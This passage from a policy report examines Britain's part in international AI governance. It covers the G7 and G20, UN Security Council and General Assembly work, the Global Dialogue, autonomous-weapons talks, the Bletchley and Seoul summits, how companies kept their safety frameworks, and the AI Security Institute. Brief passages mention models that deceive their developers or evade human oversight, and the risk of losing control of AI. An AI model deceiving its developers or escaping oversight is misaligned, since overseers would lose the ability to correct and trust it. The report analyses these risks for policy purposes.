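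The G7's limited membership matters more for some of Britain's aims than for others. Its members can compare testing methods or warn each other about a dangerous American model, and including rivals could make governments less willing to share sensitive findings. But a rule that humans must keep control of AI would have to cover Chinese developers too, so the G7 is too small to set one. Alden and Chan recommend the G20, where China and the G7 countries already meet. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, but the United States will chair the G7 that year and decide how much time its members spend on AI safety.

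## What has Britain done on AI at the United Nations?

In July 2023 Britain called the first formal meeting of the UN Security Council on AI, which remains its clearest AI initiative at the UN. The General Assembly created the UN's lasting institutions for AI, a scientific panel and a dialogue open to every government, and other countries wrote or steered the main texts. Britain has taken part in that work and offered expertise, but has kept its own largest AI projects outside the UN.

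### The Security Council

Security Council members take turns to preside for a month, and the president can choose the subject of a special meeting. Before Britain's turn in July 2023, its deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, said he wanted "a serious discussion on the opportunities and risks of AI", according to PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023). The headline overstates Kariuki's request, which was for a discussion. The proposal for a UN watchdog came from António Guterres, the UN secretary-general.

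In *Letter dated 14 July 2023*, Britain's ambassador, Barbara Woodward, told the other Council members that AI might help peacekeepers watch ceasefires as they happen, or let mediators consult large numbers of people in their own languages. It might also help someone design a weapon of mass destruction, or stir up a conflict with faked video. She suggested that the Council promote the good uses, give outside experts a platform, affirm the need for co-operation, and take account of AI in its mandates and resolutions. The last idea had some practical promise, because the Council could, for example, tell a peacekeeping mission to track AI-made disinformation. She did not propose a new body or a resolution on AI.

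The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting on 18 July. In *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, he offered four principles. AI should be open, meaning that it supports freedom and democracy; responsible, in keeping with the rule of law and human rights; secure, meaning safe and predictable by design; and resilient, with public trust in the technology and protection for critical systems. Few Western governments would have disagreed, and Cleverly said that Britain was building on the work of the OECD, the G20, UNESCO and others. His one new proposal was for Britain to bring world leaders together outside the UN that autumn, for "the first major global summit on AI safety".

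Other speakers wanted more from the UN, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of the two experts Britain had invited, suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security. Mozambique wanted an intergovernmental agreement to govern and monitor AI. Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body that would pool expertise and make it available to every country. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and the other invited expert, argued that governments needed to develop reliable ways of testing AI systems, or they would leave the future to a few companies. Within months, Britain took up Clark's idea at home by founding its own institute.

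The Council adopted no resolution. Russia, which has a veto, had doubted that AI was the Council's business and wanted specialists to discuss it for several years first, according to Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council’s AI meeting, key takeaways* (2023). A British proposal for binding rules would almost certainly have failed, and even a working group would have needed Russia's consent, so Britain had reason to keep its aims modest. American and Chinese diplomats spoke, but their countries sit on the Council anyway. Britain's contribution was to choose the subject, the experts and the timing.

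Two months later Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, also promoted the British summit on AI at the UN. He told the General Assembly that nations would meet there to "understand it, govern it, harness its potential and contain its risks", according to UN News' *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit* (2023). He said that governments had built guardrails for earlier inventions only after the technology had developed, but should build them for AI while it was developing. He also said that Britain would work with "like-minded allies" at the UN.

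Other countries have since kept AI on the Council's agenda. The United States held a meeting on it in December 2024, and South Korea held an open debate in September 2025. The United Nations said the debate aimed to "foster a shared understanding" of the technology. It also produced no resolution. David Lammy, who had become deputy prime minister earlier that month, spoke for Britain. In his speech, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, he reminded members that Britain had been the first to bring AI to the Council. He was more alarmed than Cleverly had been, saying that superintelligence was "on the horizon" and warning of new chemical and biological weapons and of wars that start or spread through miscalculation.

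Lammy's remedies were mostly British. He pointed to the AI Security Institute, which he said had more dedicated researchers than any other body in the world, and to the British secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. He welcomed a report by Guterres on military AI as a chance for states to build new safeguards, but did not name any. He did not mention the scientific panel or the global dialogue that the General Assembly had created the month before, although Guterres launched the dialogue in New York that week.

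### The General Assembly

The Assembly has produced more on AI than the Council, but Britain has been much less prominent there. In March 2024 the United States put forward the first general resolution on AI, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. China followed in July with one on helping poorer countries build their own capacity. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, so their adoption doesn't show how strongly Britain felt about either. More than 120 countries sponsored the American text, so sponsorship is weak evidence of any one country's commitment. A better sign of Britain's role is that it put forward no resolution in the eight months after Bletchley, while the United States and China each got one through without the other objecting.

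That September, again without a vote, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, called it "the first universal agreement on AI governance". UNESCO could also claim to have been first, because its members, including Britain, had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. But the Compact also promised something new, a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The Assembly set up both in August 2025, in a resolution that ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes as a significant step towards safe and trustworthy AI. The ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, helps to run the dialogue and so has an interest in presenting the resolution favourably.

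Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations on the Compact, and Costa Rica and Spain led those on the 2025 resolution. None of the four is a leading AI power, so a medium-sized country can take a leading part in the Assembly's work on AI if it is willing to spend months finding wording that every other government can accept. Britain did not do this for any of these texts.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity, so a British scientist on the panel does not speak for the British government. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

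The panel's preliminary report came out shortly before the dialogue in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) highlights its finding that the length of software task AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Experts who met in July to discuss the summer's meetings noted that the panel and the International AI Safety Report had identified many of the same risks, including threats to jobs and the misuse of biology. This overlap may mean that Britain's support for the older report helped to shape what the UN now treats as the main questions. But the panel has a mandate from all the world's governments, which a report with a British secretariat cannot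 easily have.

The American government has moved away from this UN work since Donald Trump returned to office. At the Security Council's debate in September 2025, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. Britain has not joined in that objection, but it also has not asked the UN to do much more than exchange evidence and views, which is about as much as the American government will tolerate.

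### The first Global Dialogue

Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, counted delegations from 163 countries and over 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. On either count, more governments took part than in any earlier meeting on how to govern AI.

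In his opening remarks, Guterres demanded common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of checking their risks, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He also proposed a child safety pledge that would require companies to test any system children can reach and submit it to independent oversight. He wanted a global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries.

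The delegates did not negotiate a declaration. Instead the co-chairs wrote a summary, in which they saw four areas of "emerging convergence", listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can benefit, so poorer ones need sustained investment.
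- Governments and companies must protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring existing efforts together.

None of the four is specifically about frontier models or the loss of human control, although safe and secure AI was one of the four themes on the agenda. This reflects what most governments wanted. The ITU found that in the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. By making frontier safety its main concern, Britain is therefore asking most other states to care about something they rank below access to the technology.

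Seema Malhotra, a junior Foreign Office minister, spoke for Britain in the session on safety. Luxembourg sent its prime minister, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg highlights trust based AI governance at UN dialogue* (2026). Germany sent its federal minister for digital affairs, and the United States sent a White House adviser. Britain was changing prime ministers at the time, which may explain why nobody more senior came.

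According to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, the moderator asked Malhotra which shared evidence and testing methods mattered most for trust across borders. Malhotra described the AI Security Institute's work on evaluating models and testing safeguards. She said that Britain chaired an international network on measuring advanced AI, and that trust depended on such testing and "not just the simple high-level principles". On development, she said that Britain was helping to build AI tools in more than 40 African languages and supporting 13 AI laboratories. The British government usually talks about frontier risk, but raising development was sensible because the delegates had come to discuss capacity.

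Later in the same session, Pakistan's delegate criticised the kind of work Malhotra had described. He said that "a small number of states and firms" too often set the standards for trustworthy AI through national safety institutes in which most of the world has no voice. He argued that safety depends partly on language and culture, so standards written without developing countries would be "exported rather than shared". He wanted all nations to write the standards as equals, under the UN.

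Qinghua Lu, a researcher at Australia's national science agency and a member of the scientific panel, had given a partial answer before Pakistan spoke. She described a joint exercise by the international network of AI institutes to test how language models perform in different languages. Each country tested different languages using the same method, and they compared the results. No country could have gathered as much evidence alone. The exercise shows that a small group can allow for differences of language, but Pakistan's complaint was that only the group's members choose what to test and what counts as a pass, and that remains true.

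Some of Britain's allies wanted the UN to have a bigger role. France's delegate said that UN organisations should be at the forefront of drawing up common safety and security standards, and that countries should work together on the independent evaluation of models before release. According to EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Union offered to share its experience of making AI law and stressed that the scientific panel must be free of outside pressure. Germany announced that it would found its own institute to evaluate advanced AI, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The job the German minister described is close to that of the British institute, though he did not say that he was following Britain. Katie Strickland, the American adviser, told the same plenary that only voluntary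 co-operation between government and industry could keep up with the technology.

Tanner and colleagues report that several of the experts who reviewed the dialogue a fortnight later saw it as the first real chance for developing countries to influence how the world governs AI. Others found it abstract and were unsure where it would lead. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, although more than 500 of the written submissions had asked for it to continue.

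On 23 November 2026 Guterres asked for much more, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. A week later Andy Burnham, who had addressed the Assembly in September, proposed an agreement that humans must keep control of AI, but to the G20 rather than the UN. The G20's leaders are due to meet in Manchester in November 2027, at about the time Guterres's deadline expires. A G20 agreement could become part of a UN framework, but it could also give large countries a reason to think they had already done enough.

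### Autonomous weapons

The dialogue covers only civilian AI. Governments discuss lethal autonomous weapons in separate talks in Geneva, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Guterres called them "morally repugnant" at the dialogue and said international law must ban them.

Successive British governments have opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons, arguing that the laws of war already cover such weapons. Those laws require commanders, whatever weapon they use, to distinguish between soldiers and civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions. The governments also argue that people can keep enough control without approving every shot, by limiting where, when and against what a weapon may operate.

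Supporters of a ban do not think a machine can apply those laws. At the Council meeting in 2023 Malta's ambassador, Vanessa Frazier, said that machines cannot make human-like decisions about distinction, proportionality and precaution, and called for a ban on autonomous weapons that use AI. Brazil said that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Cleverly acknowledged at the same meeting that AI raised moral questions about who answers for "lethal decisions on the battlefield", but proposed no rule to settle them. A treaty could set a minimum level of human control, whereas existing law leaves each army to decide how much is enough. Opponents reply that the states most likely to build such weapons would not sign it.

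Britain has put more effort into voluntary standards. In *Foreign Secretary Speech*, on diplomacy in the digital age, the minister approvingly cited Britain's work with Singapore on responsible AI in the military. Such work can spread good practice among willing armed forces, but it does not bind others.

Governments agreed at a conference on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but the conference did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so Britain must at least have accepted the decision, though this does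 not commit it to a treaty.

The talks will test Burnham's commitment to his principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He was concerned about very advanced models, which pose a different problem from a weapon that does what its commander intended. But other governments may ask why Britain wants a global agreement on human control of AI in general while opposing a treaty that would require it for weapons. Britain could answer that limits on a weapon's use are a form of control, but it would then have to explain why those limits should not be written into law.

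### Did Britain prefer groups it could steer?

Critics can argue that Britain helps to exclude many countries from discussions of AI by consistently taking its proposals to groups smaller than the UN. Cleverly and Dowden both used the UN to announce a summit whose guests Britain would choose. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Burnham has now chosen the G20, which Britain will chair. At the Geneva dialogue, Costa Rica's minister cited the panel's finding that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance.

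A common objection is that the UN is too slow, and the dates support it. Member states promised the dialogue in September 2024 and held its first session in July 2026, 22 months later. If the software improves as fast as the panel says, it would have changed a great deal in that time. Britain took less than four months to go from Cleverly's announcement at the Security Council to the opening of the Bletchley summit.

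The UN also lacks the means to check what companies tell it. The scientific panel reviews evidence and has no laboratory for testing unreleased models. A review presented in Geneva found that only 87 of 623 AI projects run by UN agencies involved more than one agency. Alden and Chan warn of a "hollowness risk", meaning that the panel and the dialogue may never get the resources to change anything. They do not conclude that small groups are better. They were also worried about a Chinese-led rival to the G7, which has since gone ahead, with 29 countries signing an agreement in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization.

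Universal membership does not guarantee that everyone can speak either. An Indian researcher due to speak in Geneva on reporting AI incidents could not get a visa in time, so a colleague read out her contribution.

These are good reasons for building a testing institute outside the UN and starting with the few countries that could help, but they don't explain why Britain has asked the UN for so little. Testing a model takes confidential access and scarce skills. Deciding which risks to test for, in which languages, and what level of safety to aim for is a political choice, on which small countries can also have a view. Britain could have offered the institute's methods to the General Assembly as a draft for other states to amend, but it has mostly presented them as British achievements that others can share.

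Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests a more useful role for Britain. The UN cannot impose limits on the United States or China, but it can help other countries agree on shared terms, comparable ways of classifying risk and common forms for reporting incidents. Costa Rica proposed in Geneva that governments do much of this before the next dialogue. Chatham House thinks Britain is well placed to rally middle powers behind this work because it has strong safety researchers, talks to both Washington and Beijing, and has ties to poorer countries through the Commonwealth. Britain will be halfway through its G20 presidency when the dialogue reconvenes in New York in May 2027. It could ask governments outside the G20 what they want from an agreement on human control before G20 members settle the text.

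## What did the AI summits that Britain started achieve?

The AI summits that Britain started have had two main achievements, neither of them legally binding. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States and China both accepted in writing that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to publish rules for handling such models. Later hosts have continued the series but focused more on investment and development than on safety.

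### Why Britain set up a new forum

The idea of a London summit on AI is older than the worry about frontier models. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested that Britain hold a global meeting on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). The committee thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. Ministers did not hold such a meeting until after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by then they wanted to discuss risks closer to those the committee had played down.

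When Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, some critics complained that he was adding another process to a crowded field, according to Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023). But none of the existing bodies focused on frontier AI, and each either lacked China as a member or gave Russia a veto. As host of a new meeting, Britain could choose the subject and the guests.

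Calling a meeting also suited Britain, which had few other means of influence. Ritchie and colleagues point out that it lacks America's direct influence over AI companies, the European Union's power to shape markets and China's economic weight.

Sunak put Matt Clifford, who later wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and Jonathan Black, a senior official, in charge of preparing the summit. In the last week of October, the government published a paper on the risks of frontier AI and a list of safety practices that developers could adopt. Several leading companies published their own safety policies at the government's request. Sunak also announced a British testing institute that week. Chatham House did not expect the summit to produce a new regulatory framework, but thought the summit and the institute could be important first steps.

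### The dispute over China

Sunak's most disputed decision was to invite China. Liz Truss, his predecessor, publicly asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that the Chinese government sees AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy required trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, makes the fuller case for inviting China. Neither China nor the West wants a terrorist to build a biological weapon with help from any country's model, and neither wants its infrastructure to use a model that deceives its developers. Governments can discuss these dangers without agreeing about censorship or human rights. Singer accepts that some technical exchanges could improve China's AI, and thinks Britain should examine them carefully.

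Britain included China in only part of the summit. A Chinese vice-minister attended on the first day, and China signed the declaration. On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met company executives to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among those present. Leaving China out of the second day reduced the risk of giving away sensitive information, but it also meant that the second-largest AI power missed the most practical discussion.

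According to Singer, Chinese leaders were repeatedly praising Bletchley a year later, and senior officials had called for measures to prevent the loss of human control over AI. The praise suggests that China valued the invitation. It is less clear whether Bletchley changed any minds in Beijing, because Chinese scientists had their own reasons to worry about AI.

### What the Bletchley Declaration says

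Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, and New Zealand joined in October 2024, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories include India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and three African states (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), but not Russia.

The signatories accepted that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", both when people misuse them and when the models do not do what people intended. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also admitted that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the dangers hard to predict. The declaration therefore covers the full range of AI safety, including loss of control, which G7 leaders left out in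 2026.

The promises are much weaker than the diagnosis, because a government could keep them all without passing a law or delaying the release of any model. Signatories agreed to identify risks that concern them all, build shared scientific evidence, develop their own "respective risk-based policies", support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They also agreed to collaborate "as appropriate" and recognised that their approaches might differ.

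The Bletchley Declaration said that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. It did not limit what models may do, require tests before release, or set up a body to check compliance. It also did not define catastrophic harm.

The declaration recommends that countries consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. This wording looks British, since the British government called its own AI policy "pro-innovation". Britain's larger contribution was getting rivals to sign. Ritchie and colleagues call the declaration the first major international one on AI safety signed by both the United States and China. Neither country had to change its conduct to sign, but a government that later dismissed catastrophic risk would be contradicting a text it had accepted.

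The agreement on testing was more practical, but companies were slow to keep it. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Anthropic has since given the institute early access to some of its most powerful models, but the government had no way to make companies act faster.

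### What governments agreed in Seoul

Britain co-hosted the second summit with South Korea on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ten countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). These were the same governments that had discussed testing on the second day at Bletchley. Britain had therefore formed a working group of allies within a summit series it presented as global.

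Ministers from a wider group agreed a separate statement the next day. They aimed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, the points at which governments would agree that a model was too dangerous without further safeguards. A model might cross such a threshold if it helped someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the statement, but China did not, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The signatories also resolved to support future editions of the International AI Safety Report, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

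Shared thresholds would have given governments a common test for when to act, something the Bletchley Declaration lacks. The ministers wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but its statement contained no thresholds.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments also announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Four more joined later, bringing the total to 20.

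*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) required each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company took adequate precautions. The company had to explain how it chose the thresholds, test its models against them, and say in advance what it would do if a model reached one. It had to publish all this in a safety framework by the Paris summit.

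For example, a company might decide that its models must never give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. It would test each new model for that ability. If a model had it, the company could add filters or restrict access, then test again. If the danger remained, the company would have to keep its promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The weakness is that the company itself chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether its precautions are good enough. Governments may contribute "as appropriate". A company may also change its framework if it tells the public and gives its reasons.

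Several companies had begun to publish these frameworks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Britain therefore did not invent them, but it and South Korea added a deadline and a much longer list of companies, some of them outside the United States.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

Twelve of the 20 companies have published a framework for severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The total was still twelve in September 2026, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026). All three Chinese signatories are among the six, so the commitments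 have done little to make Chinese developers explain their safeguards.

Some of the twelve were late or incomplete. Just after the Paris deadline, the Midas Project (2025), an American campaign group, found that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

The frameworks are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is hard for a young industry, but a company that copied the best practice already found among its rivals would have scored 51%.

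Every company scored below 25% on the central promise of the Seoul text, which was to set a limit on acceptable risk. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Outsiders cannot tell when a company has crossed a threshold that has no clear meaning.

xAI gives a concrete example. Stelling and colleagues report that its draft framework contained specific limits on what its models could do. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the draft limits. The final framework, published in August, left them out. xAI also released the model without the usual report on its tests, although it had promised to share such results.

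Companies have also weakened their frameworks after publishing them. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. But the companies also added 173 new commitments.

The Seoul text requires companies to explain their changes in public, and they have often done this badly. Where a company published an account of its revision, the account did not make clear how a particular commitment had changed in 64% of cases. In 30% of cases, it did not mention that kind of commitment at all. Weaker commitments were more likely to go unexplained than stronger ones. Google DeepMind, for instance, announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds, but it had deleted from one of them a doubling in the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration.

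These figures depend heavily on judgement. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, and only Zhu checked it against the texts. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from different evidence. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, and that some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but Zhu also notes that Anthropic openly explained why it was loosening commitments to act alone. These changes bear directly on the promises companies made in Seoul, which included no exception for a rival that carried on.

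Critics said in 2024 that voluntary pledges would not be enough. The British technology department replied, through Computer Weekly, that the agreements "speak for themselves" and called the company commitments "a historic first". They were a first, but that did not settle what would happen if a company broke them. The critics have mostly been right so far. A company that published nothing has faced no penalty under the Seoul commitments, and neither has one that published a framework and then weakened it.

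The commitments may have had more effect through laws passed elsewhere. The European Union's code of practice asks developers of advanced models to maintain a safety framework, and California requires large developers to publish one. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking the framework it published, according to Stelling and colleagues. By the time these rules came in, companies had a year or more of practice in writing such documents, which made the requirement easier to defend. It is less clear that the Seoul summit led to the laws, since the leading American companies had frameworks before it and European legislators were already writing rules for advanced models.

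Companies have since made pledges elsewhere. Six of the Seoul signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a joint commitment at the White House that extends to outside audits and supervision by company boards, according to 유 (2026), in *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대*, a Korean news report. That commitment is also voluntary. Another set of promises, the ten Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, grew out of a meeting that King Charles held in Scotland. They are weak evidence of leadership by the British government, because a non-profit, the Ditchley Foundation, drafted them, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

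### From safety to investment

The summits' names changed with their subject, from the AI Safety Summit in Britain to the AI Action Summit in France and the AI Impact Summit in India. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement, which was about inclusive and sustainable AI.

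India's summit, in February 2026, was the first in the series held in a developing country. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes a five-day gathering of heads of state and technology executives that ended with a $200 billion boost for India. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed a "decisive shift" from theoretical hazards to spreading the benefits of AI. However, the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model soon showed that the hazards were becoming less theoretical.

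The New Delhi Declaration starts from the principle of welfare for all. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), its seven themes include skills, access to AI, science and economic growth. Safety appears under the heading of trustworthy systems. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary schemes such as one for pooling research capacity across borders.

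| Summit | Main government text | Signatories | US | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; 29 since October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 | No | Yes | No |
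| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 89 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Counts of the New Delhi declaration's supporters vary because governments kept joining. Daily Sabah reported an initial 86 countries and two international organisations. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian public information site Vikaspedia, gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations.

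The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only ones that both the United States and China have signed, and neither limits what AI developers may do. When ministers in Seoul aimed for something more specific, China did not sign. Britain could run into the same problem at the G20 in 2027.

Britain signed in New Delhi, according to techUK, the British technology industry's trade association. Every other G7 member signed too, so this shows little about British influence on the text. Britain had more to do with the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published earlier that month, which a British secretariat helped to produce. The report gave delegates an up-to-date account of frontier risks, but they did not use it to set any limits.

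Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Britain can fairly take credit for starting a series that other countries want to continue and that now attracts three times as many signatories as it did at the start. But it has not been able to keep the series focused on AI safety, the subject it chose. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the main texts from Bletchley, Seoul and Paris and describes them all as voluntary.

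### Who was left out, and what was left out

Many critics of Bletchley thought the government had invited the wrong people. Just before the summit opened, more than a hundred trade unions, charities and academics told Sunak in an open letter that he had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI. They wanted governments to deal with harms already affecting people, such as unfair decisions about jobs or benefits. The government did invite some civil-society groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the discussion "broad and inclusive", but the government's statement on testing from the second day lists only political leaders and technology companies.

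The critics were right that harms to ordinary users needed attention. The Future of Life Institute reports that families have since sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that the companies' chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves. The Bletchley Declaration mentions bias, privacy and fairness, but its detailed agenda is about frontier risks. The New Delhi summit drew far more countries and gave more attention to social benefits, but its declaration committed nobody to anything definite on safety.

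On 2 February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee said that the government's policy on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, had become too focused on a narrow view of safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). It warned that without more effort on economic opportunities and near-term dangers, Britain would lose international influence and come to depend on foreign technology firms. It also saw a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which big companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

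The committee thought the government's "apocalyptic concerns" were exaggerated, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. It considered cyber-attacks and child sexual exploitation more pressing. Ministers had already argued in their 2023 white paper that people would be more willing to use AI if they trusted it, so safety and growth went together. They could also point out that the new testing institute's remit included AI's effects on society. By the time peers debated the report in November 2024, Labour was in office. Its action plan soon put growth first, much as the committee had wanted.

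Later events support the committee on several points. AI has made cyber-attacks a more urgent problem, and the American restrictions of June 2026 showed how much Britain depends on foreign companies. Its concern about regulatory capture also looks sound, because at the Seoul summit governments let companies write the standards the public would judge them by.

The committee's view of catastrophic risk now looks less convincing. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, but the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support slowing or pausing development under certain conditions. AI companies may gain from making their products sound powerful, but they have much less to gain from proposing to stop work on them. Their proposals depend on competitors in other countries, including China, stopping at the same time, and do not define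 what would trigger a pause. The shared thresholds that ministers promised to work on in Seoul could have provided that trigger.

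## What does the AI Security Institute add to Britain's standing?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives Britain its best claim to expertise on AI safety. Its staff have found dangerous flaws in new models that the developers then fixed, and other governments use its software to run their own tests. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release. It depends on companies agreeing to give it access and on other governments finding its work useful.

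### From a taskforce to the Cabinet Office

The institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a small team inside government, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). A foundation model is a general-purpose model like the one behind ChatGPT. Ministers gave the team an initial £100 million, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that autumn, and made it a permanent institute at the time of the Bletchley summit.

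In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said the new institute would test advanced models, research ways to make them safer, and share what it learned. DSIT argued that developers had no common standard for testing their own models and that outsiders could not check the results. It also thought that only governments could run some of the tests, because these require secret knowledge. To judge whether a chatbot's advice about a weapon would work, for example, a tester has to know what would work. DSIT said the institute would not be a regulator, declare any model safe or take responsibility for release decisions.

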